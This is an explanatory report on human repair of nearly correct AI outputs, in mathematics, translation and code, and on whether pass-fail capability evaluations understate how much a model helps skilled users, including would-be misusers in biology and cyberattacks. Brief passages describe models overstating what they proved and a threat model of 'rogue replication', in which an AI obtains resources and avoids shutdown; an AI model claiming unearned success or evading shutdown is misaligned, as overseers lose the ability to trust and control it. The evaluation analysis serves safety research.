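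Models increasingly finish proofs without human repair. Ten days after the false start at Christmas, Barreto and his friend had a proof of Erdős Problem 728, a question about when one product of factorials divides another. GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a system that writes proofs in Lean, produced the proof together. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026), this is the first Erdős problem regarded as fully resolved autonomously by AI.

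A much more important result followed in May 2026, when an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Erdős. He had asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows hardly faster than *n*. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) say in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* that the model generated the mathematics in one shot, and that people then used another AI tool to improve the presentation.

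In other cases, agents make the repairs. Liu describes a system, Rethlas, in which one agent writes a proof and a second lists its errors and gaps without seeing the first one's reasoning. The first agent revises until the list is empty. GPT-6 Astra needed many rounds of human guidance to prove the Manin constant conjecture in number theory, while Rethlas, using the same model with OSVerify as the checker, proved it without human help. Rethlas had the checker and probably more computing time, so the comparison isn't one of equal resources.

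Human help can save time even when an AI can solve the problem without it. Pharos took just under 20 hours to find a new proof of a known theorem in algebraic geometry by itself. When experts gave it hints at the start, it found the same proof in about 11 hours and 40 minutes. The hints saved about eight hours of computing, which may or may not be worth more than the experts' time.

Mathematicians also do a lot of work on proofs that are already correct. After reading the unit-distance proof, Will Sawin saw that a single prime number could replace the many that the model had used, and he and his coauthors published a shorter and more general version. Modified versions of the argument for Problem 728 solved two more Erdős problems. In another of Liu's examples, Rethlas refuted a conjecture about matroids, which are abstract models of dependence, in just under five hours. Its users turned the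 counterexample into a general method and used it to refute a second conjecture, which the agent had not identified as within reach.

The outputs were correct, so this isn't strictly repair. But someone who checked only whether each proof was correct would miss these gains too.

The problems where human repair matters are getting harder, and nobody knows how hard they will get. In June 2026, none of the four systems in First Proof made substantial progress on Problem 4. By November, Liu was listing AI-assisted claims to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The mathematician who announced the claimed proof worked with Claude, Anthropic's model, and released it in Lean, reportedly at about 17 million lines. Nobody could find a gap in a proof that long by reading it, as Lackenby did with his.

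Lean can check a proof, but it would also accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. When OpenAI released a proof about the equations of fluid flow in September 2026, with a Lean certificate of about 230,000 lines, mathematicians disputed whether the formal statement matched the informal one.

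## What must a person know to repair an output, and when does repair do harm?

Lackenby had an advantage over most people who try to repair a draft, because a reviewer had already found the gap in his proof. Otherwise, he would have had to notice that the proof was wrong and find the faulty step before he could correct it. Noticing an error, locating it and correcting it take different knowledge, and a person can be good at one and unable to do another.

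### Noticing an error

To notice an error, a person needs something to compare the output with. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States, many of whom said they check AI output, for example against other online sources. That works for a date or a melting point, but not for an open problem, where no source has the answer. The survey relied on self-reports and did not measure how many errors people catch.

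A person can roughly check an output without a source to compare it with. *The AI Research Assistant* (2026) describes models that gave a wrong mathematical formula with complete confidence and then endorsed it when asked to verify it. The paper lists numerical tests that contradict the theory as a warning sign. Anyone who can put numbers into a formula can run such a test, even if they couldn't derive the formula.

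Missing material is harder to notice than a wrong statement. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. To spot an omission, a reader has to know what should be there. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so some of the high scores may come from reviewers that flag too much.

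A repairer also has to judge which errors matter. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI checker on 60 published AI papers. The checker flagged 316 possible mistakes, and people confirmed 263 of them. Of the confirmed mistakes, the checker rated 76 as more substantive and people rated 86 that way, but only 62 were in both groups. Someone who fixed only the confirmed mistakes that the checker rated as more substantive would have left 24 that people rated that way.

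### Finding the faulty step

An error often becomes visible some way after the step that caused it. A misread condition can look fine for several steps and then produce an absurd result. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) therefore prompts a model to find "the originating step, not just the symptom". A person who fixes only the absurd result leaves the misreading in place.

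In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) gave evidence that locating an error can be harder than correcting it. They collected 2,186 solutions to simple tasks, such as sorting words, written by Google's PaLM 2 model, with the first mistake in each one marked. In one solution, the model had to sort "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity". The fourth step left out "hypochlorite", but the final answer had all four words in the right order, so checking only the answer would have missed the mistake.

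GPT-4 did best of the five models Tyen and colleagues tested, but it correctly located the first mistake, or recognized that there was none, only 52.9% of the time. When the researchers told a model where the mistake was, its results improved on all five types of task.

People without special training marked the mistakes for four of the task types and almost always agreed with each other, which suggests that the models were failing at something most people can do. Their agreement doesn't measure their accuracy, because the majority's view counted as correct. The puzzles also needed no specialist knowledge.

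Those models are now outdated, and newer results are mixed. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that models still struggled to locate the first wrong step in a student's solution, even when given a reference solution. A corrected version of the student's own work helped more, probably because a reference solution can take a different route, so a step that differs from it isn't necessarily wrong.

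*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that models can locate their errors precisely if they divide their reasoning into separate steps, though smaller models miss the first error more often. The paper treated the judgment of three other models as correct, so it could not detect an error that all three overlooked.

Knowing where the error is may not be enough either. *MMErroR* (2026) used 200 examples of faulty reasoning to test models that read both images and text. Showing a model the faulty reasoning hardly helped it reach the right answer, and marking the wrong step helped a little. Naming the type of error helped most, perhaps partly because it gives away some of the correction.

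On research-level proofs, finding an error still looks much harder than confirming one. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, present OSVerify, the checking tool that found mistakes in 11 OpenAI preprints. They asked one model to judge both whole answers to First Proof problems and single proposed errors in those answers. The score is the chance that the model ranks a bad item as more suspect than a good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.68 on whole answers and 0.90 on proposed errors.

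In economics, *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026) similarly found that models did not conclude on their own that a published result was wrong. Once the author pointed out a suspected flaw, the models could follow the argument and do the algebra, and the best of them could complete a proof whose key idea had been identified.

### Knowing how to correct it

Some errors are easy to correct, but only for a person with the right background. In one of Liu's examples, the agent Rethlas proved a result about algebraic groups in 44 minutes but cited the wrong source for a key step. The theorem it needed is in a copyrighted book, and Rethlas has to quote in full every theorem it cites. To avoid reproducing the book's text, it cited a survey whose version of the theorem leaves out the part that the proof needs. A specialist who knows the book can repair the proof by changing the citation. A reader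 who doesn't know the book and looks up the survey will find what seems to be a gap in the proof and may not know how to fill it.

A repairer also has to know what else depends on the faulty step. Danus, another agent Liu describes, records which results rest on which, so withdrawing one result also removes everything built on it. A person with an ordinary proof or spreadsheet has to trace these dependencies alone.

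No single person or model needs to know everything a repair requires if several share the work. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) tracked who introduced, caught and fixed each error in three experiments run by a person and a group of AI agents. Between 59% and 68% of the corrections involved at least two participants. The agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical sense. In 8% to 18% of the corrections, the person caught an agent's error.

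### Could the repairer have done the task alone?

Glyph argues that any consequential task needs a human expert who "must be capable of independently doing the job". If he is right, a person who can repair an output could have done the task without it, and the model seems to add nothing. This is the strongest objection to treating near misses as useful, but how well it holds up depends on what the person lacks.

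If the person could do the job but more slowly, the model saves time. *Chowla's non-vanishing conjecture over 𝔽_q(T)* (2026) is a number theory paper whose authors developed their main ideas between 2019 and 2026. Two GPT models drafted parts of two technical proofs, which the authors then rewrote. The authors could presumably have written those parts themselves, though they don't say how much time they saved. They also credit a model with an "elegant trick" in a third proof, so a model may give even people who can do most of a job an idea they hadn't thought of.

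The objection fails if the person can fill a gap but would not have found the approach. Suppose a proof needs ten ideas and a mathematician could find only six of them, so they cannot finish it alone. If a model's draft contains nine of the ideas, the missing one is equally likely to be any of the ten, and the mathematician can see what is missing, they can complete the proof 60% of the time. With two ideas missing the chance is 33%, and with three it is 17%.

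The weak point in this argument is the assumption that all ideas are equally likely to be missing. First Proof's referees noticed that models tended to pass quickly over the hardest step. If the draft lacks the same idea the mathematician lacks, it doesn't help, however complete the rest is. Lackenby's repair worked because he knew how to fill the gap in the system's output.

Experts sometimes lack an approach that a model can find. *A proof of the Grothendieck join-meet positivity* (2026) reports on a project that its mathematicians began in early June 2026 and discussed at length with ChatGPT, which supplied the main strategy for a central theorem in late September. The paper doesn't describe repairing a flawed draft, so it is evidence about who found the approach, not about repair.

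A person who can neither find nor fix the error gains nothing from repair. An early attempt to prove the Manin constant conjecture is an example. The conjecture is that the Manin constant, a whole number attached to certain elliptic curves, is always 1 or −1. *On The Manin Constant* (Chi, Liu and Nie, 2026) reports that Ping Nie, who had never studied number theory, asked two models to prove it. The models claimed to have succeeded, but the team found that they had proved only the weaker statement that the constant divides another number. A person in Nie's position with no number theorist to ask could easily have announced that the conjecture was proved when it wasn't.

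But such a person can still succeed if somebody else supplies what they lack. Zhuoni Chi, one of Nie's coauthors, obtained a full proof by giving the models mathematical guidance. Nie, who had not seen that proof, went back to the earlier, weaker result. He told a new session that the approach behind it was wrong and that a 22-page proof with a new idea existed. The agents then found a cleaner proof, which became the basis of the paper.

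Nie's prompt contained no number theory. He needed to learn that the first attempt had failed and that success was possible, and the agents did the rest. This was closer to drawing a new output than to repairing the old one, but it shows that a person who can't repair an output alone may still get a correct one with very little expert help.

### An error that twelve checks missed

The new proof also contained a mistake. Chi ran 12 independent checks on it with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and all 12 reported that it was correct. Liu then checked it using OSVerify with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The tool found a false claim about the coefficients of a power series and suggested a fix for the three places it affected. A second run with GPT-6 Astra found nothing more. According to Nie, Ye and colleagues, human readers had missed the mistake too.

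If each of the 12 checks had an independent 20% chance of catching the mistake, they would all have missed it only 7% of the time. So either the mistake was very hard to see or the checks tended to miss the same errors. The proof would have passed even under the rule that *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) recommends, which is to reject a proof if any of several reviews reports an error. Using different methods of checking may help more than repeating one, as it did in Litvak's study, where the AI reviewers together caught 22 more errors than the best one alone.

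The Manin case is a single success reported by people with an interest in the tool, since Liu helped write both the proof and the OSVerify paper. In a controlled test with a deliberately weak model, OSVerify rejected 58% of the wrong First Proof answers while rejecting at most 5% of the valid ones, compared with 36% for a vote among 16 ordinary reviews. That is a clear improvement, but OSVerify still accepted about two in five of the wrong proofs.

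People can accept a wrong answer even when they could have answered the question correctly themselves. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues gave some consultants at Boston Consulting Group access to GPT-4. On a business problem the researchers chose to be beyond the model's abilities, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those without it.

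A current model might well solve that problem, but the result still shows that people who can do a task alone don't always notice when a model has done it wrong, and that some of them would have done better without a draft. This complicates the objection that a repairer needs no help.

### When the draft sets the direction

A flawed draft can also keep a person or a model on a bad approach, as it did with Verma's small models. Something similar may have happened in the work on the Manin constant. Chi at first built on Nie's failed attempt, and the model stayed with its approach even after he told it that the old techniques weren't working. The turning point came when he told it to consider global properties, such as rational points, instead of only local geometry.

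Giving that advice took more knowledge than noticing that the model was stuck. Chi had to recognize that the whole approach was the problem and suggest a better one. But nobody ran the same prompts without the old draft, so the model might have got stuck without it too.

People can be just as attached to a mistake, especially their own. *LeanSide* (2026) describes students who used an AI checker to find errors in their linear algebra proofs. The checker flagged an expression in one student's proof as an undefined operation. The student was sure it was defined, searched the web, and found an AI-generated overview that began "Yes, you can". The student took this as confirmation without reading the rest.

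A later message from the checker, that a matrix can't equal a single number, made the student reconsider. The student went back to the search results and saw that the overview was about particular kinds of norm and that the checker had been right. The first message had been correct, but the student needed a second explanation to give up the mistaken belief.

In the same study, the checker translated each step into formal language and back into English, and it sometimes corrected a small slip on the way, such as a missing transpose. Students discovered the slip by noticing that the translation differed from what they had written. A student who didn't compare the two closely could have believed the original step was right.

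### When the fix isn't the end

A repaired output can still be wrong. Liu describes an AI-assisted manuscript by Q. Tang on a conjecture, presented by Joel Kamnitzer in 2022, that two differently constructed bases are the same. GPT-6 Pro drafted the proof and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reviewed it. OSVerify then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro fixed it, and ChatGPT and Codex reviewed the new version three more times without finding a problem. But OSVerify found another error that also invalidated the proof.

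Liu doesn't say whether the repair introduced the second error or whether it was already there. Either could easily happen, since a draft may contain several errors, as the flawed First Proof answers did, and a change to one lemma can break a later step that relied on the old version.

Suppose that a repair always removes the known error but introduces a new one 20% of the time, and that the reviewer catches half of these new errors and sends those outputs back for another repair. After the first repair, 80% of outputs are correct, 10% go back, and the reviewer accepts 10% that contain a new error. Once all repairs are finished, about 11% of the accepted outputs are wrong. If the reviewer caught 90% of new errors, about 2% would be wrong. A person who can write a fix but can't check its consequences may therefore produce a polished output that is still wrong, and the next user has less reason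 to suspect an error.

### Does skill raise or lower the gain?

Less skilled people often gain more from AI when its output is good. Dell'Acqua and colleagues compared consultants' scores with and without GPT-4 on tasks the model could do well. Those who started below average improved by 43%, and those who started above average improved by 17%. These figures don't show who gains more from a flawed draft, because a person then has to find the flaws.

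As with the digit counter, the person in the middle may gain the most from flawed drafts. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose everyone spends 20 minutes reading a wrong draft before deciding whether they can repair it.

| Person | Time to do the task alone | Share of drafts they can repair | Time saved by each repair, before reading time | Average gain per draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 10 hours | 5% | 8 hours | 4 minutes |
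| Intermediate | 4 hours | 50% | 2.5 hours | 55 minutes |
| Expert | 30 minutes | 95% | 15 minutes | −6 minutes |

The expert can repair nearly everything but would finish sooner without the draft. The novice has the most to gain from a successful repair but can rarely make one, so the novice's overall gain is small, and it would disappear if they sometimes accepted a wrong draft as correct. That risk is real, since the less experienced developers in JetBrains' survey were more likely to think AI's solutions were better than their own.

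Skill probably lowers the gain from repair on routine work that an expert can do in half an hour, but raises it on work at the limit of what experts can do. Even the best mathematician may be unable to solve an open problem alone, so more skill makes repair more likely without reducing the possible gain. Lackenby's repair and the Manin constant proof both fit this pattern, although two successes can't show how common it is.

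## Do evaluations that count only fully correct outputs miss this help?

Evaluations that count only fully correct outputs can miss this help, because they give a zero both to a proof that Lackenby could complete and to one that nobody could. This is fine if the score is only used to measure how often a model finishes a task by itself, but a developer can't infer from a low score that the model is unable to help anyone.

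### What the inability argument requires

According to Clymer and colleagues, a developer who argues that a model is too weak to be dangerous has to show that the model fails the proxy tasks after extra training, that this training reliably brings out whatever ability the model has, and that the model will keep failing while it is in use, even if it learns or somebody modifies it.

The developer also needs a margin of safety, because a model can become more capable after the test if somebody finds a better way to prompt it or connect it to other software. The testers are unlikely to have found the best way already. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring the margin on a continuous scale, by testing the model on separate parts of each task and on easier versions of it.

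A person who repairs the model's outputs has much the same effect as better software, since both supply something the model lacked during the test. So the margin has to be wide enough to cover what a user can add.

A shorter version of the argument, that a model gives people no uplift if it fails the task alone, holds only if the failed outputs are worthless to them. The full argument includes that premise, because failing the proxy tasks is also supposed to rule out plans that people carry out with the model's help. But the premise is easy to overlook when choosing a test. One of Clymer and colleagues' illustrative proxy tasks, a substitute for giving a terrorist instructions, is to answer more than half of a set of questions correctly. A model that gets 45% right fails, though a user who could tell its right answers from its wrong ones might still learn a lot.

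### Two models and twenty tasks

Suppose a person has 20 spreadsheet tasks that would each take an hour by hand. A model answers almost instantly, and reading each output takes six minutes. Model A gets none of the tasks right, but the person can repair 12 of its outputs in 12 minutes each and has to do the other eight tasks by hand. Model B gets two tasks right, and its other 18 outputs are useless.

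As a share of the time the work takes by hand, the average cost with Model A is

0.1 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.62,

and with Model B it is

0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 0 | 2 |
| Near misses | 12 | 0 |
| Useless outputs | 8 | 18 |
| Total time for someone who can repair | 12.4 hours | 20 hours |
| Total time for someone who can only select | 22 hours | 20 hours |

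The model with the lower score saves the repairer 38% of the time, and the other saves none. For someone who can only select correct outputs, the scores rank the models correctly, although neither is worth using.

More generally, let *c* be the time to draw and review an output divided by the time to do the task by hand, and let ρ be the repair ratio for near misses alone. The share of time saved is then

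*w* + *q*(1 − ρ) − *c*.

An all-or-nothing test measures only *w*. Even if *w* is zero, the model saves time whenever *q*(1 − ρ) is larger than *c*. With the figures in this example, three near misses in 20 would be enough.

For someone who couldn't do any of the tasks alone, the number of tasks finished may be a better measure than time. That person would finish 12 with Model A and two with Model B, assuming they could still make the repairs. But if the 20 tasks were all necessary steps in a single project, they couldn't complete the project with either model.

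### Does the harm need a person?

Nearly correct outputs matter much more for claims about misuse, where a person using the model to do harm can fix its mistakes, than for claims about autonomy, where the fear is that a model could do something dangerous by itself.

METR's late-2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max covered two risks that could lead to AI systems taking control from people, but not misuse. One was "rogue replication", in which an AI system gets the money and computers it needs to run independently and avoids being shut down. All-or-nothing scoring suits this risk quite well. A model that can rent a server but can't pay the bill will soon stop running, because it has no user to pay for it.

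Even then, the test should let the model check and correct its own work, since it could do so in reality. An AI system might also have human help. Clymer and colleagues mention that it could collaborate with people who want to do harm. Those people could then make the repairs.

The other danger was that AI would make AI researchers more than ten times as fast. People are involved here, but repair can't produce so large a speedup, because it would leave a person less than six minutes for work that used to take an hour. METR thinks that reviewing, correcting and understanding AI-written code in detail probably takes more than 10% of the time needed to write it, at least in some areas. Even if every correction were easy, reading the code would use up the six minutes. Only a model that needs almost no supervision could reach the threshold.

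Repair matters more when the threshold is lower, such as the sustained doubling in the pace of its own AI progress that Anthropic watches for and would need to attribute to AI. If every output were wrong, but reviewing it took 10% of the time needed to do the task from scratch and repairing it took 20%, each task would take 30% as long. People would then work more than three times as fast with a model that never passed a test. The overall pace of research would probably rise less, because researchers also have to wait for experiments and computing power.

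OpenAI's highest threshold for computer attacks, Critical, is almost entirely about what a model can do on its own. OpenAI explained in September 2026 that a model meets it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems "without human intervention". A model also meets it if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. A model could meet neither condition and still produce work that a skilled attacker could finish. But OpenAI also has a lower threshold, High, so the company doesn't necessarily consider a model below Critical harmless.

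### Can a score below an expert's rule out help for a beginner?

Some developers test for misuse by comparing the model with people at different skill levels. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through an example of how to support the claim that a model can't raise a technical person without security expertise to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to find a piece of text hidden in a computer system. The solver either finds the text or doesn't, so a computer can score the result instantly.

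To interpret the score, evaluators need to know how well a beginner and an apprentice do with only an internet search. Suppose a beginner solves 2 of 20 exercises, an apprentice solves 10 and the model alone solves 8. The model scores below the apprentice, but a beginner who keeps its 8 solutions and repairs 3 of its failed attempts solves 11, one more than the apprentice.

Goemans and colleagues' template can account for this problem. Besides automated tests, it allows for tests in which an evaluator gives the model hints and experiments in which people do the tasks with the model's help. They warn that an inability argument is less credible without reliable data from such experiments. They also recommend cautious thresholds to allow for improvements the evaluators don't know about. If the limit were five exercises instead of ten, the model in this example would exceed it.

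Automated tests are still useful for judging misuse because, as Goemans and colleagues point out, a skilled attacker might build the model into an agent that can do more than the attacker could by chatting with the model.

### What do developers score in practice?

Evaluations score several things, and the mixture has changed as models have improved. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which describes Google DeepMind's approach, lists multiple-choice questions, tasks for agents, written answers that people grade, and trials that measure how far a person gets with the model's help. It recommends such trials when other tests leave it unclear how much the model would help different kinds of user.

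In their inability argument, they treat failure on the proxy tasks as evidence that a model can't enable severe harm. But they add that evaluations should ideally capture "gradual improvements across scales rather than through a binary pass-fail approach", for instance by setting milestones within a longer task.

Anthropic's *System card* (2025), a report on the abilities and risks of its new model Claude Opus 4, already combined trials with people, expert tests and automated tasks. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 would give people dangerous help, so it released the model with stronger safeguards. The company's current policy, adopted in February 2026, puts less weight on ruling a capability in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview.

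The September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 without safeguards, describes how experts in biology and chemistry tried to develop harmful scenarios with the model and then rated the results on two scales from Anthropic. One scale measures uplift from 0, nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search, to 4, rare insights that few experts could provide. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighboring fields. No expert gave it a 4. Ratings in chemistry varied widely. Two experts thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it a 0.

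The other scale rates feasibility from 0 to 3, which is close to measuring how much repair a plan needs. A plan with fundamental errors in several steps gets 0. A plan with a plausible structure gets 1 if filling its gaps would take substantial outside expertise, and 2 if only narrow gaps remain. A plan gets 3 if a motivated expert could carry it out without significant changes. All-or-nothing scoring would give 0 to every plan rated below 3.

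Anthropic also uses all-or-nothing scoring, but doesn't rely on it alone. In one automated biology test, an output succeeds only if it meets all five criteria, and a model reaches the lower of two levels of concern only if it succeeds on all ten targets. Mythos 5.1 succeeded on one. Anthropic warned that the automatic grader may reject valid approaches and accept ones that wouldn't work, and it plans to drop the test. Based on all its evidence, it decided to treat the model as possibly able to give people with basic technical training significant help with known weapons, despite the low score.

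Anthropic drew a different conclusion about new weapons, where the threshold is whether the model could replace the rare specialists that a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic called its automated tests necessary but not sufficient for its decision, and also relied on expert judgment. It decided that Mythos 5.1 does not meet this threshold, partly because the model makes mistakes that take significant expertise to catch. A team without a specialist who could catch an error can't repair the output, even if it is nearly correct. The testers saw that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward.

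Another of Anthropic's exercises suggests that expertise may matter less than this. Five biologists, working with experts in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease. Two teams included a specialist in plant diseases and three didn't. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. However, every team had the model, so the exercise can't show how much the model added. The teams also produced plans, which are easier to get right than experiments.

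### Which conclusions relied on failing scores?

Developers' 2025 claims about cyberattacks are the closest case. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) reviewed reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and found that the companies seldom explained why a score meant a model was safe.

OpenAI said its models weren't dangerous because they solved too few professional-level capture-the-flag exercises and solved realistic scenarios only when given the solution code. But its Deep Research system had solved 70% of the professional exercises, and Stein-Perlman points out that OpenAI never said what score would have changed its conclusion. Google DeepMind's scores were low enough to suggest that its models were safe, but it didn't publish its thresholds either.

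Anthropic came closest to stating the hidden premise. It wrote that models without the skills tested by one set of exercises were unlikely "to either conduct autonomous operations or meaningfully assist experts". A failing score directly supports the claim about autonomous operations. The claim about assisting experts also requires that experts can't do much with the model's failed attempts. Anthropic reasoned that real systems are harder to break into than the exercises. That provides a margin of safety when a model works alone, but an expert can do the parts that the model can't.

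The same reports' conclusions about biology usually had a different weakness. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat experts on three of four biology tests, but the company classified it as only "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. Google DeepMind said Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet "consistently or completely" help people through the key stages. But a model can fall short of that standard and still help some people part of the way.

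Newer conclusions about the strongest models rely less on failing scores. When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities in its next model, it cited expert assessments as well as test results. Developers may still rely on scores for weaker models, though. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic concluded that the model didn't cross the threshold for automating AI research, because it scored below Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. That seems reasonable, because a more useful model, like Model A, could score lower on one test but is unlikely to score lower on all of them.

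A model below a threshold may also help considerably. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 didn't cross its threshold for new weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought the version without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

Stein-Perlman also criticizes developers for giving models only one attempt at a task. After Google DeepMind allowed several attempts on its test of AI research, the score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if one of ten attempts succeeded, because it expected that someone could easily improve on a 10% success rate. This kind of scoring gives credit for what selection can achieve, but a model whose ten attempts were all nearly correct would still score zero.

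### Reasons to trust a failing score

A test can overstate a model's usefulness as well as understate it. METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. METR found a similar gap outside programming, where agents that could solve many hour-long coding problems made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine or organizing a simple party. METR therefore treats its test results as a rough upper limit on what agents can do in the real world.

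This is a good reason not to worry that an agent with a low score could still act alone. It is weaker evidence about a person working with the model, because the person may be able to correct those mistakes. Counting every pass as a success overstates the model's usefulness, counting every failure as worthless understates it, and nobody has shown that the two errors cancel out.

Near misses may also be rare. In the First Proof results, most of the proofs with incorrect mathematics were beyond repair. In Dibia and colleagues' study, however, programmers saw some value in about two in five of the failing programs. A low score is therefore a better guide to a model's usefulness in some fields than in others.

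A model's help with the easier steps of a project may not matter much if it fails at the step that stops most people. If Model A's eight useless outputs included the only task that the person couldn't do alone, repairing the other 12 would save time on a project that the person still couldn't finish. Many harmful plans probably have such a step. Anthropic notes that the processes it worries about require a lot of skill and often fail at one of many steps.

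The most skilled people may not need the model. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) suggests that well-resourced groups might find it easier to act directly than to get help from a model that isn't much more capable than people are. They would be like the expert programmer who can write a function faster than fix one. But models have improved a great deal since 2024, and Anthropic's judgment about Mythos 5 suggests that this is no longer a safe assumption.

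Developers can also act before a model reaches the level that worries them. Shah and colleagues describe setting a safety buffer, measured in months or in the computing power used for training, and choosing test scores that show when a model has come that close. The buffer gives some protection against help that the tests missed. But it fails for a model like A, whose score of zero is below even the most cautious threshold. To detect such a model, the developer would need easier tasks or tests of individual steps.

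### When does failure mean little help?

A failing score is good evidence of low uplift if the model also fails at the separate steps of the task, including those its users can't do themselves. It is also good evidence if the users can't notice or correct the model's errors and have nobody to do it for them. That is more plausible for a lone beginner than for a team, and even a beginner may have access to a second model that can find errors. A failing score is also good evidence if the harm requires a speedup so large that the time spent reading drafts would rule it out.

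Otherwise, someone with the relevant skills has to read the failures. Suppose that reviewing an output takes 10% of the time needed to do the task by hand, and that an expert reads 50 randomly chosen failures from a model that never succeeds. If none is a near miss, near misses probably make up less than 6% of the model's outputs. Even if every repair were instant, people would then spend more time reading the outputs than they saved by repairing them.

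The same result would be less reassuring about people who couldn't do the task at all. If one output in 50 were a near miss, someone who drew 50 independent outputs would have a 64% chance of getting at least one. They would still have to recognize it among the other failures, but they might be willing to spend weeks looking.

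## How could an evaluation measure what a skilled user can finish?

An expert can judge which of a model's failed outputs seem repairable, but this is only an estimate until somebody repairs them. Evaluators can get firmer evidence by recording the edits a correction takes, the steps the model completed, the hints it needed, the time experts spent on repairs, and how well people did in a trial with the model. These measures can lead to very different conclusions about the same output.

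### How many edits does a correction take?

Since at least the 1990s, researchers in machine translation have measured errors by correcting them. *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation* (Snover, Dorr and colleagues, 2006) counts the fewest edits needed to turn a machine's translation into a reference translation, then divides by the number of words in the reference. An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one word, or moves a run of words any distance, and every edit counts as one.

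In one of their examples, the reference is "Saudi Arabia denied this week information published in the American New York Times". The machine wrote "This week the Saudis denied information published in the New York Times". Turning the machine's sentence into the reference takes four edits, and the reference has 13 words, so the edit rate is 31%. But the machine's sentence is fine apart from the missing "American", so three of the four edits improve nothing.

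The human-targeted translation edit rate, or HTER, avoids this problem. A person first corrects the machine's sentence until it is fluent and has the right meaning, and a computer then compares the output with that corrected version:

HTER = (fewest edits from the output to its corrected version) ÷ (words in the reference).

In the example, a person only has to insert one word, so the rate drops from 31% to about 8%. On 100 Arabic sentences translated by two systems, the average rate was 49.6% when measured against ready-made references and 33.5% when measured against human corrections.

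The smallest correction can take more work than a larger one. Snover and colleagues coached their annotators to make as few edits as possible, and a good correction took three to seven minutes per sentence. Without that coaching, an annotator could paste in a reference translation, which takes seconds but gives a much higher edit rate. The annotators knew what each sentence should mean because they had reference translations, but they still overlooked small errors. A second round of checking changed another 0.63 words per sentence.

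Timing translators at work gives a better idea of effort. In *Assessing Post-editing Effort in the English-Hindi Direction* (2021), translators took 63% less time overall when they corrected machine drafts than when they translated from scratch. One translator was 7% less productive with the drafts, while another was 410% more productive, or about five times as fast. The translators left some sentences unchanged, so the saving combines selection and repair. In *DivEMT* (2022), correcting drafts from the better of two translation systems was faster than translating from scratch in every language tested, although the gain varied a lot.

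Older translation systems helped less. *Post-editing Productivity with Neural Machine Translation* (2019) describes a study of literary translation in which correcting drafts saved 36% of the time with a neural system and 18% with an older statistical one. In a 1994 study of a still older kind of system, correcting drafts on paper was 7% faster than translating from scratch, and correcting them on a computer was 20% slower.

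Translation probably suits repair unusually well because the translator has the original text next to the draft, and a wrong word in one sentence rarely spoils the next. In a long calculation, however, one wrong sign among 10,000 symbols gives an edit rate of 0.01% but may take days to find. Renaming a variable that appears 200 times counts as 200 edits and takes a few seconds. Consistent with this, edit similarity was only weakly related to perceived effort in Dibia and colleagues' study of programmers.

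### How many steps did the model complete?

*Step credit* scores an output by how many stages of a task it completes, even if it doesn't finish the task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, uses it in a simulated attack on a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours.

According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average but never finished, so all-or-nothing scoring would give it zero. Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and finished in three of ten attempts. The Decoder reported that a newer version later finished in six of ten.

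Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps combines uneven attempts. The three complete runs account for 96 of roughly 220 steps, so the seven failed runs averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. Someone who wanted to repair a failed run would have gained less from the newer model than the two averages suggest.

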